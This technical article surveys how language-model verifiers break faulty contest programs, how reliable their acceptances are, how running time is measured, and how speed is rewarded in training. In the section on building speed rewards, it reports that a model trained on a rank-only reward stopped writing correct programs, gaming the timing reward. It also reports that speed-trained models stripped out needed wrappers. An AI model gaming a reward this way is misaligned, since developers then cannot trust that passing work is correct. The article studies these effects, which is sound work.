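Deng and colleagues tested Arbiter on 2,125 bad programs. Most came from UOJ-Bench, a collection of faulty contest submissions. The rest came from their own benchmark, USACO-Judge, which contains 900 C++ programs for 39 problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Five language models and five people wrote these programs, and a third of them are good. The table shows the share of bad programs that each system broke with a valid input. Arbiter is a trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model in the first two rows.

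| System | UOJ-Bench, Easy | UOJ-Bench, Hard | USACO-Judge, Easy | USACO-Judge, Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, no tools | 16.70% | 10.85% | 32.04% | 21.65% | 16.10% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with tools | 41.34% | 31.47% | 79.44% | 45.88% | 40.61% |
| Arbiter | 61.48% | 50.66% | 96.64% | 79.38% | 62.67% |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 78.71% | 77.01% | 90.66% | 91.97% | 81.51% |

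Tools and training each added more than 20 percentage points. GPT-5.5 still did better overall by reading the code once, without running anything. Its output cost about $0.29 per program, compared with $0.0045 for Arbiter. These estimates leave out the cost of running Arbiter's tools, but the gap is wide enough to matter for a verifier that has to check millions of programs in training.

The first row also shows that verdicts alone can be misleading. Without tools, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rejected 88% of the programs in the Hard part of UOJ-Bench but broke only 11% of them. Every program in that set is bad, so a model that rejected everything would score 100%. On the Hard part of USACO-Judge, the same model accepted only a quarter of the good programs, and its verdicts were right 64.6% of the time, slightly less often than if it had rejected every program.

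Requiring a working witness also discards some correct diagnoses. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's explanations and judged 83% correct. Among explanations that came with a witness, the witness made the program fail for 71.6% of the correct ones and 10.3% of the wrong or vague ones. So Arbiter sometimes explained a fault correctly but failed to build an input that triggered it.

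#### Slow programs among Arbiter's successes

Depending on the test set, time-limit failures made up 11.8% to 29.9% of Arbiter's successes, and most of the others were wrong answers. Most of its valid inputs were under 1 KB, but between 7.0% and 23.9% were at least 1 MB. On every set, that share was larger than it was for the same model with tools before training. File size is only a rough guide to whether an input tests speed. In the equation problem that WEDGE solved, three numbers were enough to make a program slow, and a huge input may expose an arithmetic overflow instead of a delay.

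Arbiter's training pool included 7,950 near-misses, programs that scored between 76 and 99 out of 100 on the official tests. Of these, 3,107 (39%) exceeded the time limit, compared with 1,600 (22%) of the 7,200 programs that scored between 1 and 75. We would expect this pattern if slow programs pass all but the few largest tests. But Deng and colleagues filled the pool by quota, and the counts for the weaker programs are all round numbers, so the mix of failures may partly reflect their choices. We therefore can't infer from these figures how common slow programs are among ordinary near-misses.

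### The quadratic clean-up loop

Arbiter also broke some programs that the official tests had accepted. One had scored 100 out of 100 on a hard USACO problem about up to 200,000 cows that play a version of rock, paper, scissors, each with a fixed strategy. After the main calculation, the program groups cows with identical strategies and runs a clean-up loop with c² iterations for each group of c cows.

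The cost depends on how the cows are distributed, as this table shows for 200,000 cows on the machine assumed earlier.

| Groups | Cows in each group | Loop steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 | 2 × 10⁵ | 2 ms |
| 1,000 | 200 | 4 × 10⁷ | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200,000 | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 400 s |

A full-sized test in which most cows have different strategies would therefore finish quickly. The loop exceeds a two-second limit only when about 14,000 cows share one strategy, and the official tests evidently contained no group that large.

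Arbiter needed seven turns to find the failure. It compiled the program, confirmed that it passed the examples in the problem statement, and wrote a brute-force solver to compare it with. The first version was too slow, so Arbiter rewrote the comparison to run 2,000 random cases in one batch, and the program passed them all. Random comparison is a poor way to find this fault because a brute-force solver can handle only small cases, on which the loop takes almost no time.

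Arbiter then checked the running time, found a quadratic loop in the code, and built an input in which every cow has the same strategy. The program exceeded the time limit on this input in the sandbox. Arbiter also enumerated a small case of the same kind and confirmed that the correct answer is zero, because every game is a tie. The external judge validated the full input and confirmed the failure.

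Reading the code revealed a possible flaw that random testing could not, but running the program was still necessary because a quadratic-time loop is harmless if the rest of the program keeps the groups small. The failing input shows that the problem's rules allow a group large enough for the loop to cause a failure.

### Slow programs are harder to break

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Problem Solving*, built UOJ-Bench from submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese contest site. Users can try to break each other's accepted programs by submitting new inputs, called hacks. The site adds each successful hack to its tests and reruns every full-score program on the problem. The benchmark's Hard set has 1,046 programs that passed the standard tests until a user broke them, and its Easy set has 479 programs that fail those tests.

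Xu and colleagues gave each model the problem and the faulty program, and asked for a short Python script that prints a failing input. The models had one attempt and could not run any code, so the test measures how well they find faults by reading alone. The table shows the share of programs in the Hard set for which they found a failing input, by type of failure. The program counts in the headings are calculated from the published percentages.

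| Model | Wrong answer (650) | Time limit exceeded (332) | Crash (64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 66.3% | 42.5% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.5% | 35.2% | 56.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 41.9% | 25.3% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 13.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 6.5% | 2.4% | 14.1% |

All nine tested models found failing inputs less often for slow programs than for incorrect ones. Xu and colleagues explain that the slow programs in their data typically use algorithms that become inefficient only on particular adversarial inputs, so a model must get both the size and the structure of the input right.

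GPT-5.2 failed to break 433 programs, and 191 of them (44%) were slow, compared with 32% of the original set. If a developer used such a model to remove bad programs, slow ones would make up a larger share of the bad programs that remained.

Arbiter seems to have a similar weakness. Wrong answers made up 77.1% of its successes on the Hard set, so time-limit failures made up at most 22.9%, even though they account for 32% of the programs. The comparison is rough because a slow program may also give a wrong answer on another input.

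Models break many more programs when they get more attempts. Gemini 3 Pro broke 93 of a sample of 100 Hard programs when it had 100 attempts at each. GPT-OSS-120B is much cheaper, but 20,000 attempts still cost about $1 per program. The Universal Online Judge receives about 100,000 submissions a year, so Xu and colleagues estimate that checking them all this way would cost around $100,000, compared with less than $500 for the ordinary tests.

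#### CodeHacker

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives models a more elaborate set of tools. One agent runs the target program on small inputs to test its guesses about possible faults. It also uses Python for calculations, including exact counts of the steps a suspicious loop would take in the worst case. Other components then write generators for full-sized inputs, including one for stress tests and one for programs that rely on weak hashing.

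The models searched for inputs that would break programs that had passed a benchmark's tests but failed the official tests. An input counted as a hack only if it obeyed the problem's rules, the reference solution passed on it, and the target program failed. DeepSeek V3.2 broke 64.8% of the programs with step-by-step reasoning on and 23.8% with it off. GPT-5-Mini broke 51.4%.

Shi and colleagues do not give separate figures for slow programs, and they name time and memory failures as an open challenge for the system. Removing the stress-test component lowered GPT-5-Mini's success rate only from 51.4% to 50.1%. This small drop is weak evidence about how much the component helps catch slow programs, because stress tests also expose crashes and overflows, and another component can write inputs that cause time-outs.

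Shi and colleagues also used the hacks to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, and tested it on 287 problems from AtCoder. Based on their percentages, the model solved 122 problems on the first attempt before training, 126 after training with the original CodeContests+ tests, and 134 after training with the added hacks. The eight-problem gain over the original tests is small enough that chance could explain some of it, and the results don't show whether the model learned to write faster programs.

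### What an "accepted" verdict is worth

UOJ-Bench and CodeHacker give the model only bad programs, so neither tests whether it can recognise a good one. A verifier used in training has to accept good programs and reject bad ones. If it accepts every program it fails to break, the chance that an accepted program is good depends on how often the verifier breaks bad programs and how common bad programs are.

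Suppose half of all programs are bad, and a search breaks 62.67% of the bad ones, as Arbiter did overall. Then 27% of the programs that survive are bad. If 95% of all programs are bad, 88% of the survivors are bad, or 78% if the search has GPT-5.5's success rate. These percentages would be higher for slow programs, because the success rates for them in the table above are lower.

*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes contest programs and uses this kind of rule. A "Hacker" agent attacks each program by up to three routes and declares it safe if they all fail. The default is three rounds. The reliability of that declaration depends on how often three rounds would break a bad program of the same kind.

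Arbiter can do better because it can reject a suspect program without finding an input that makes it fail. On the Hard part of USACO-Judge, 83% of the programs it accepted were good, and it accepted 67% of the good ones. That means it accepted about 7% of the bad programs. If only one program in twenty were good, the same error rates would mean that only about 35% of the accepted programs were good.

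Arbiter's reward also makes it fairly likely to accept programs. If the model has found no witness, it earns about 0.20 for rejecting a bad program and giving a legal input that doesn't make it fail, and 1.00 for accepting a good program. On average, accepting therefore earns more whenever the program has more than about a one-in-six chance of being good. Deng and colleagues tried subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance, which raises that threshold to about 40%. In a comparison of early versions on the Hard programs, the penalty increased precision from 77.8% to 81.0% but cut recall from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left the penalty out of the final Arbiter because wrongly rejecting a good program also does harm when a developer is choosing among candidates.

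Programs accepted by an official judge can also be wrong. Xu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to search for failing inputs to 4,854 randomly chosen programs with full scores on the Universal Online Judge. With ten attempts per program, the model found failing inputs for 200 of them, or 4.1%. The true share of incorrect programs is probably higher, since the model misses many faults. If a benchmark treats official verdicts as correct, a verifier that finds a real fault in an accepted program is marked wrong unless someone checks the failing input. Deng and colleagues do check, and they count an accepted program as incorrect if it fails on a valid input.

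An acceptance is more reliable when it comes with an argument that covers every input. Arbiter accepted another USACO program, which keeps a grid of numbers and updates one cell at a time. Arbiter compared it with a brute-force solver on 100,000 random cases and found no difference. It then calculated that each update can affect at most 625 regions of the grid, so the 30,000 updates the problem allows can cause at most 18.75 million changes. The program finished a full-sized test in 0.088 seconds.

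The bound of 18.75 million holds for every valid input, including those Arbiter never tried. But the external judge checked only that the verdict agreed with the official tests, so an acceptance based on a faulty bound would have earned the same reward.

### What a witness depends on

A witness shows that a program is wrong only if the problem's rules allow that input. The clean-up loop fails because the rules allow 200,000 cows to share a strategy. If they limited each strategy to 100 cows, the loop would take at most 20 million steps and the same program would be fast enough.

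Shi and colleagues found validators that got such rules wrong. One problem involves a social network of up to 2,000 people and at most 100,000 friendships. The validator in CodeContests+ ignored the friendship limit and allowed every pair of people to be friends, which makes nearly two million friendships. A good program designed for 100,000 could run out of time on such an input, and a verifier would wrongly reject it. Another validator ruled out zero, a legal value, so no test could expose a program that mishandled it.

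Shi and colleagues have a model test each validator with illegal inputs it might wrongly accept and legal inputs it might wrongly reject, then repair the faults. People had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on difficult problems. Deng and colleagues instead had experienced programmers write a validator for each of the 39 problems, because USACO publishes its tests and solutions but no validators. The *USACO Judge* dataset stores these validators with the reference solutions and resource limits (2 seconds and 256 MB for one of the easiest problems).

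A witness also depends on the reference solution. If that solution times out too, CodeHacker doesn't count the hack, so a slow reference solution can let other slow programs go undetected, as it can in Klear-CodeTest.

A time-limit witness can also stop working when the hardware changes. The Universal Online Judge has upgraded its machines, and some programs that once timed out on a hack now finish in time. Xu and colleagues reran every candidate and dropped those that now passed. The dropped programs take as many steps as before, and a larger input might still make them time out, but the problem's size limit may not allow one.

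Most software outside programming contests has no complete specification of valid inputs. A model can still find an input that makes such a program run for an hour, but someone then has to decide whether a real user could send it.

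## Measuring running time and rewarding it

A verifier needs only a rough clock to reject a program that takes 100 seconds when the limit is two. It needs far more precise measurements to tell which of two correct programs is faster, or to reward a model for writing the faster one, and these are hard to get because running times are noisy.

### Seconds and instructions

A program rarely takes the same time twice on the same input. The operating system may pause it to run something else, and a run may start with more or less of its data already in the processor's cache, a small store that is much faster than main memory. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, by a team at Meta, cites a case in which identical code seemed to run 1.91 times faster.

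Counting instructions avoids most of this noise, and several of the fuzzers do something similar. The count hardly changes between runs, so one run can reveal even a small difference. But an instruction that fetches data from main memory can take a hundred times as long as an addition, so the program with fewer instructions is sometimes slower. The Meta team cites this mismatch with clock time as a drawback of using instruction counts as rewards.

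The team models a measured time as the true time with two errors:

measured time = true time × (1 + e₁) + e₂

The error e₁ is proportional to running time, so it matters equally for short and long runs. The error e₂ is a fixed delay, such as the time it takes to send the program to a free processor, and it can be large compared with a short run. The team found a fixed difference of 53 milliseconds between two states of its own timing system. That is 60% of a run that takes 0.088 seconds, the average for the original CodeContests tests in its training set, but only 4% of a run that takes 1.3 seconds.

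The team then simulated how often noise would hide which of two programs was faster. One program was 20% slower on average, and the tests resembled those of LiveCodeBench, with 35 per problem, most taking about 100 milliseconds. With a fixed error of around 100 milliseconds, a time limit identified the faster program only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, even though the team picked the best limit afterwards. Comparing the programs test by test and counting wins worked better, because errors on different tests partly cancel out. Both methods worked better when the tests took longer to run.

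Averaging 30 runs also reduces random error to less than a fifth of that of a single run. But repetition doesn't reduce errors that affect every run alike, such as those caused by a machine running slower today than it did yesterday.

### Four efficiency benchmarks, run 30 times

Efficiency benchmarks score a model's correct programs on speed. *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs* (Le, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked whether four of them can detect a difference in speed. For each task, these benchmarks supply a baseline solution and a supposedly faster one. Le and colleagues ran both 30 times on the benchmark's own tests, one task at a time on an otherwise idle desktop computer.

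With 30 runs of each solution, there are 900 ways to pair a run of one with a run of the other. If the two are equally fast, each should win about 450 pairings. Under the Mann–Whitney test that Le and colleagues used, a difference is significant when the supposedly faster solution wins roughly 560 or more.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Runs per solution in the original study | "Faster" solution significantly faster |
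|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 1 | 5.6% |
| Enamel | 164 | 6 | 6.7% |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 5 | 13.6% |
| Mercury | 256 | 1 | 4.3% |
| All four | 1,538 | | 6.11% |

Only 94 of the 1,538 supposedly faster solutions were significantly faster. If all the solutions were equally fast, about 5% of them, or 77, would pass this threshold by luck. But lucky wins would usually be narrow, and in 92 of the 94 tasks the faster solution won at least 74% of the pairings. The win rate shows how consistently a solution is faster, not by how much, so a solution that is 1% faster on every run would win all 900 pairings. In the significant cases, the average gain ranged from 6.6% to 27.1%, depending on the benchmark.

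Le and colleagues tested only for an improvement, so the other 1,444 tasks include any whose "faster" solution tied with the baseline, ran slower, timed out or failed a test.

Le and colleagues read the code for 308 of these tasks to find out why the benchmarks showed no gain. In 15 of them, the two solutions were identical. In another 84, the changes, such as renaming variables or reordering conditions, should not affect speed. (EffiBench's faster solutions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early language model.) The remaining 209 contained a plausible improvement, usually a better algorithm, that the tests did not expose.

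In one Enamel task, the program must decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The baseline tries every triple, while the faster solution goes through the pairs and looks up the third number in a set. The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which make 20 triples or 15 pairs. A list of 2,000 numbers would make 1.3 billion triples or 2 million pairs. At the speed assumed earlier, the baseline would take 13 seconds and the faster solution 0.02 seconds. Both programs stop as soon as they find a triple that works, so the test would also need numbers that force a long search. A list of positive numbers would do this, because no three of them add up to zero.

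#### What better tests revealed

Le and colleagues then had language models write ten new tests for each task, designed to make inefficient code run longer. One agent wrote the tests, another diagnosed any that failed on the baseline solution, and a third repaired them. The researchers excluded 99 tasks with no meaningful change, leaving 1,345. Tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a significant speedup in 323 of these tasks, and tests written by GPT-4o showed one in 342, about a quarter in each case. Tests from COFFE, an earlier method, showed a significant speedup in at most 27 tasks.

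Even the new tests exposed fewer than half of the 209 plausible improvements, 94 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 102 with GPT-4o. Some of the rest may bring no real gain. In other cases the tests were flawed. For one task, the agent wrote tests for a helper function that exists only in the baseline, so they could not run on the faster solution.

Some of the speed differences revealed by the new tests don't concern how running time grows with input size. One task asks for the longest stretch of text without a repeated character. The original tests used texts of at most 10 characters, and the new ones used texts of a million, enough to show that one solution is faster. But both solutions take a number of steps proportional to the length of the text, so the slower one will always lag by a similar factor and won't suddenly become unusable as a quadratic program does.

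The choice of tests also changed how models compared with each other. The table shows on how many of the 1,538 tasks each model's program was significantly faster than the baseline.

| Model | Original tests | Tests by DeepSeek-V3.1 | Tests by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 396 | 402 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 680 | 698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 274 | 262 |

On the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 beat the baseline on 54 more tasks than GPT-4o-mini did. On the new tests, the difference was almost 300 tasks. A code reward based on the original tests would have given most of these faster programs no extra credit.

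The new tests probably favour the models somewhat. The agents read the baseline's code and looked for inputs that slow it down, so they would not find an input that slows only the model's program except by chance. The results are therefore good evidence that the models often improved on the baseline, but weaker evidence that their programs have no inputs that slow them down.

### Estimating growth from several sizes

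A tester can also run one program at several input sizes and estimate how its running time grows. Programmers call this estimate *empirical complexity*. The simplest method is to double the input. If the time doubles, growth looks linear, and if it quadruples, growth looks quadratic. Curve fitting uses all the measurements. For each candidate growth rate, the tester finds the curve closest to the measured times, then picks the rate whose curve has the smallest error.

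Suppose the quadratic duplicate-finding program from the first section takes 20 milliseconds to start, and each measurement is off by a few milliseconds. Each curve below is a nonnegative fixed time plus a nonnegative constant times n, n log₂ n, n² or n³.

| Items (n) | Measured | Linear | n log₂ n | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 31 ms | 72 ms | 57 ms | 31 ms | 61 ms |
| 2,000 | 58 ms | 144 ms | 126 ms | 61 ms | 70 ms |
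| 4,000 | 183 ms | 288 ms | 275 ms | 180 ms | 135 ms |
| 8,000 | 655 ms | 576 ms | 596 ms | 656 ms | 661 ms |
| 100,000 (predicted) | | 7.2 s | 9.5 s | 99 s | 20 min |

Between 1,000 and 2,000 items, the time roughly doubles, so the program looks linear. The start-up time hides the quadratic part until the list gets longer. The quadratic curve is within 4 milliseconds of every measurement, while every other curve misses at least one by more than 45 milliseconds. The four runs take less than a second in total, and the quadratic curve correctly predicts that 100,000 items would take about 100 seconds. A tester could therefore reject the program without running it on a large input.

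*BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) automates this procedure for Python programs. Its framework starts from a single example input. A language model writes code that splits the input into its parts, such as a list and a number. This step worked for 82% of the CodeContests problems. The framework then enlarges the parts, separately and together, using several methods such as filling them with random values. It runs the program on each input in a sandbox, records time and memory, and fits the curves, with an adjustment that favours simpler ones. It then combines the results from the different ways of enlarging the input. Because it also fits memory use, it can flag a fast program that would run out of memory on large inputs.

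Chambon and colleagues used the framework to label almost 1.2 million human solutions to 3,105 problems. People checked 125 time labels and 125 memory labels, and agreed with 84% of the time labels and 82% of the memory labels. The programs they checked had already passed filters that removed unstable or unlikely labels, so accuracy on arbitrary programs is probably lower. Over 20 repeated runs on about 10,000 programs, the time labels were 91.9% consistent and the memory labels 89.1%.

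Similar growth rates are hard to tell apart. Between 1,000 and 8,000 items, a linear running time grows by a factor of 8 and an n log₂ n running time by a factor of 10.4, and noise and start-up time can easily hide the difference. Confusing these two rarely matters in practice, but confusing linear with quadratic growth often does.

Chambon and colleagues also used the framework to check whether models could write programs with a stated complexity. DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B, a 2025 model, wrote a correct program 70.1% of the time when speed didn't matter. It succeeded 46.5% of the time when the program also had to match the most efficient complexity class among the human solutions. A verifier that checked only answers would have missed this gap, though some of it may come from wrong labels.

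BigO(Bench)'s framework is designed to ignore the input limits in the problem statement as long as the program runs, so it may find quadratic growth in a program that will never receive more than 100 items. A verifier has to combine the fitted curve with the largest permitted input, as in the table's last row.

### When the fitted curve is wrong

A fitted curve predicts the time for a larger input only if the program keeps behaving in the same way, and many programs change their behaviour at some threshold. Suppose a program goes through n items in order 1,000 times, takes 1,000 steps to compute the result for an item, and stores the 10,000 results it used most recently. With 8,000 items, it computes each result once and looks it up afterwards, which takes about 0.16 seconds. Measurements up to that size show linear growth and predict 0.22 seconds for 11,000 items. But with 11,000 items,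 each result has been discarded by the time the program needs it again, so the program computes 11 million results instead of 11,000 and takes 110 seconds.

Processor caches cause a milder version of the same problem. The desktop computer that Le and colleagues used has a 9-megabyte cache. A list of a million eight-byte numbers fits in it, but a list of ten million does not, so the program may have to wait for main memory much more often. The number of steps still grows at the same rate, but each step takes longer, so the curve from the smaller lists underestimates the time.

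Inputs of the wrong shape are more dangerous because they can produce an excellent fit. Suppose a tester times the plain rooted-tree program from the first section on random trees, grown node by node, with 1,000 to 8,000 nodes. Once the start-up time is subtracted, the results follow n log n closely, and extrapolating that curve gives about a hundredth of a second for 100,000 nodes. But a chain of that size takes 50 seconds. More measurements of random trees would make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. Chambon and colleagues acknowledge that worst-case edge cases can mislead their framework, and they describe its labels as empirical estimates, not proofs.

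### Building a reward for speed

Models trained to write correct code have not reliably learned to write fast code. The Meta team cites SWE-fficiency, a benchmark by Ma and colleagues (2025) in which models try to speed up real software projects. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced correct changes 81% of the time but achieved only 4.1% of the speedup that experts achieved.

One remedy is to reward correct programs more when they run faster. The Meta team tried this on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, using the original CodeContests tests. It counted how often the model's first program was correct and faster than at least half of the human solutions. Training on a pass/fail reward gave 18.0%, and adding running time to the reward gave at best 18.9%. The tests were so short that differences in running time were mostly noise, so the team rebuilt the tests, the timing method and the reward.

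#### Separate tests for correctness and speed

The new dataset, DMC-Optim, has two kinds of generated tests. Correctness tests catch wrong answers, and stress tests use large inputs to separate fast programs from slow ones. As in HardTests, a language model wrote the input generators, and the expected outputs came from human solutions that agreed with each other.

The team removed a correctness test if more than 20% of the correct human solutions timed out on it. It removed a stress test only if more than 90% did, because a test on which some correct programs time out is useful for comparing speed. On the original tests, 99% of the human solutions' runs finished within 0.463 seconds, compared with 3.71 seconds on the stress tests.

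Large tests don't help if all correct solutions to a problem are about equally fast, so the Meta team kept a problem only if the spread in human running times was at least 30% of the typical time. At most 3.8% of the problems met this condition with the original tests, compared with 48.2% with the stress tests. That left 1,302 problems, of which the team used 1,000 for training and 302 for evaluation. A model trained on the rejected problems wrote programs that ranked in the fastest 30% about 44% less often than a model trained on the selected ones.

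#### Timing on isolated machines

During training, the computers that run the language model can also run the programs it writes, but then the two compete for the processor. The Meta team reran unchanged programs this way and ranked them against a fixed list of human times. The programs' rankings moved by 41.2 percentage points on average, so a program near the top could land in the middle on the next run. The team also used 36,660 pairs of measurements to try to predict from these times how long the programs would take on an isolated machine, but the predictions were worse than guessing the average.

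It therefore timed programs on a separate cluster that isolates each run. The cluster's speed still changed with its workload, which is a problem when the human times are weeks old. The team corrected for this by multiplying the stored times by a constant and adding a fixed delay. This raised the rank correlation between stored and fresh times from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means that the two orders are identical.

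#### Ranking against people

The team ranks the model's program among the correct human solutions on each test, then averages the ranks across tests. A program that ranks in the top 10%, 20% and 45% on three tests averages 25%, so it meets a top-30% requirement. The team compared 17 ways of combining the times and chose this one because its results changed by only about 3 percentage points between reruns, while it separated strong solutions from weak ones by 47.

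Averaging can hide failures that appear only at scale. Problems in the evaluation set have about 122 stress tests each. A program that ranks at exactly 20% on 121 of them and comes last on the other still averages 20.7%, and the reward does not require it to finish every stress test in time. The test where it came last might be a witness input. A strict time limit on every test would catch the slow run, but a single noisy measurement could then fail a good program. The ranking is stable largely because no single test can decide the result.

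#### Making speed depend on correctness

The Meta team compared several ways of combining correctness and speed. The table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B. All the rewards except the one in the first row use the new tests.

| Reward | Correct | Correct and in the fastest 50% | Correct and in the fastest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Pass/fail | 46.9% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
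| Higher for a shorter average time, if correct | 43.1% | 21.7% | 10.9% |
| Higher for a better rank, if correct | 47.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
| Separate credit for correctness and rank, added together | 35.8% | 25.4% | 15.1% |
| Rank only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All or nothing: correct and in the fastest 30% | 46.2% | 31.3% | 19.1% |

When the reward depended only on rank, the model stopped producing correct programs. This is a crude way to game a timing reward, since a program that skips the work can finish very quickly. Adding separate credits for correctness and speed leaves some of this incentive, because a fast program with wrong answers still earns part of the reward. The all-or-nothing reward removes it by rewarding speed only if the program passes every correctness test.

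The all-or-nothing reward also worked better than a sliding scale that rewards correct programs by rank. The team suspects that coarser rewards filter out timing noise. Every small error in the measured times changes a sliding-scale reward, but an all-or-nothing reward changes only when the error moves a program across the 30% line.

Such errors can still distort training when successes are rare. Suppose one program in a group of sixteen passes by luck and earns +1, while the others earn −1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as is usual, gives the lucky program a score of 3.87, whereas each success scores only 1 in a group where half the programs succeed. The Meta team skips this division, so the lucky program scores 1.88 and successes in the evenly split group still score 1. The team also discards results more than 30 training steps old, because the timing cluster may have changed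 speed since then.

Each training run uses 8 to 32 GPU servers for at least a day, so the team first screened the rewards in a simulation. They replaced the model's programs with human solutions of known speed and checked whether better solutions earned higher rewards. Rewards that did well in the simulation generally did well in training.

### Results on larger models

The approach also worked on CWM 32B, Meta's 32-billion-parameter coding model. With the original tests and a pass/fail reward, 30.7% of its programs were correct and in the fastest half. The new tests raised this to 35.6% with the same reward, and the all-or-nothing speed reward raised it to 50.4%. About a quarter of the total gain of 19.7 points came from better tests alone. The total gain is much larger than the variation between repeated training runs, which the team estimates at about 1.4 points either way, or the uncertainty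 from having only 302 problems, which is about 4.3 points.

CWM 32B produced correct programs almost as often under the speed reward (70.2%) as under the pass/fail reward with the new tests (71.5%). For Qwen 2.5 32B, switching from that pass/fail reward to the speed reward raised the share of programs that were both fast and correct from 28.7% to 39.6%, but lowered the share that were correct from 60.0% to 55.7%. The Meta team describes correctness as preserved because it compares the 55.7% with the 54.8% from the pass/fail reward with the original tests.

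A plain time limit can do nearly as well as ranking if the developer chooses it carefully. With a limit of 0.5 seconds per stress test, 29.4% of Qwen 2.5 7B's programs were correct and in the fastest half, compared with 31.3% for ranking. With a limit of two seconds, only 22.1% were. Limits derived from human times on each test were too strict and lowered the share of correct programs well below that of comparable runs. Ranking avoids much of this tuning, but it requires many correct human solutions to every problem.

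Training took about 25% longer with the stress tests than with the original tests, and the ranking added at most another 5%.

### What the models learned, and side effects

A faster program doesn't necessarily scale better. The Meta team trained CWM 32B with the speed reward and, separately, with a pass/fail reward, then compared the fastest of 20 programs from each version on each problem. The speed-trained model won 200 of the 224 comparisons with a clear winner. A language model then classified the differences, reliably for 174 pairs. In 47% of these, the speed-trained model won by reading and writing data more efficiently, and in 34% by making small savings such as ending a loop early. It won with a better complexity class in only 13%. The fastest human solutions won that way in 22% of their comparisons with the same pass/fail model.

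The judge picked the faster program only 68% of the time, so the classification is imperfect. But its complexity labels matched the team's own check in 94.8% of the cases it could classify. The unclassified pairs may include more algorithmic improvements, because those are harder to recognise than a faster way of reading input.

The choice of reference solutions probably explains part of this result. The human solutions had all passed the contest's tests and most of the new tests, so few are likely to be extremely slow. A model that already uses the right algorithm can still move up the ranking by handling its input faster. The reward doesn't distinguish that from replacing a quadratic algorithm with a linear one, which does far more to prevent failures at scale.

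A reward can improve typical speed while also producing more very slow programs. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* cites Afterburner, a system by Du and colleagues (2025) that trains a model to improve existing programs step by step. Its reward is the sum of scores for format, correctness and efficiency. Efficiency improved overall, but the share of solutions slower than every human reference rose from 0.33% to 7.33%. These are the programs most likely to exceed a time limit, and the average alone would not have revealed the increase.

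The speed reward also affected results outside the training problems. On LiveCodeBench, CWM 32B's typical correct program was faster than the pass/fail model's in 82.9% of comparisons, but the share of hard problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 29.8% to 25.8%. The difference was much smaller with ten attempts per problem. The benchmark's tests were short and run without a time limit, so faster programs did not score higher.

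The trained models also tended to remove parts of a program that took time to run but did not affect the answer, such as the wrapper that other software uses to call it. The training problems never needed these wrappers, so removing them sped up the programs harmlessly. In a larger project, removing them would produce a fast program that the rest of the software cannot use.

DMC-Optim's reward doesn't cover memory use. A common way to make a program faster is to store results instead of recomputing them. A model that learns to do this can earn the full reward with a program whose memory use grows much faster than its input, for example because it stores a result for every pair of items. To discourage that, a developer would have to measure memory use and make the reward depend on it.

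## Proofs and static bounds on time and memory

A proof can bound a program's time or memory on every input, while a measurement covers only the inputs that someone ran. On a tree of n nodes, the plain rooted-tree program from the first section makes one walk per node, and each walk follows at most n − 1 links, so the program takes at most n(n − 1) steps. The better program handles each node once and takes about n steps. At the speed assumed earlier, a tree of 100,000 nodes takes the plain program at most 100 seconds and the better one about a millisecond. These bounds hold for every shape of tree, including the chain that random tests almost never produce.

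The bound for the plain program is loose, since even a chain takes only 50 seconds. A high upper bound therefore doesn't show that a program is slow, because the argument behind it may be crude. A single test input that exceeds the resource limit proves that the program fails, and an upper bound below the limit proves that it passes. Without either, it remains unknown whether the program passes.

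### Why no checker works for every program

No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its worst-case running time is O(n). The same is true of O(n²) and other ordinary growth rates, even for programs that stop on every input.

A checker that could tell whether any given program runs in O(n) time would solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. For any program M that needs no input, one can build a second program, P, that takes n items and runs M for up to n steps. If M is still running after that, P stops. If M has finished, P runs for another n² steps. So P takes on the order of n steps if M never finishes, and is quadratic on all large inputs if M does finish. Checking whether P is O(n) would therefore reveal whether M ever finishes.

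P can also pass any realistic test. A Turing machine is a minimal mathematical model of a computer, and among the five-state machines that eventually finish when started on a blank tape, the slowest takes 47,176,870 steps. If M is that machine, P needs less than half a second for 47,176,869 items but more than eight months for 47,176,870. There is no general rule for how large the tests must be, because running P up to that size would again reveal whether M finishes.

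Rice's theorem, which textbooks often mention here, concerns what a program computes, not how long it takes. Two programs can compute the same function at very different speeds, so running time needs a separate argument.

Testing can refute a bound with explicit constants but not an asymptotic one. One input that takes 151n steps refutes the claim that a program takes at most 150n, whereas any finite set of runs is consistent with O(n) if the constant is large enough. A verifier with a resource limit needs an explicit bound anyway.

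The theorem rules out only a checker that is right about every program, and there are several ways to build one that is right about some. One is to reject any program the checker can't verify. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system. A checker first follows each program's possible paths, and rejects the program if it has to process more than a million instructions. This rejects some harmless programs, which lowers recall, but it keeps the operating system from running code that might never return.

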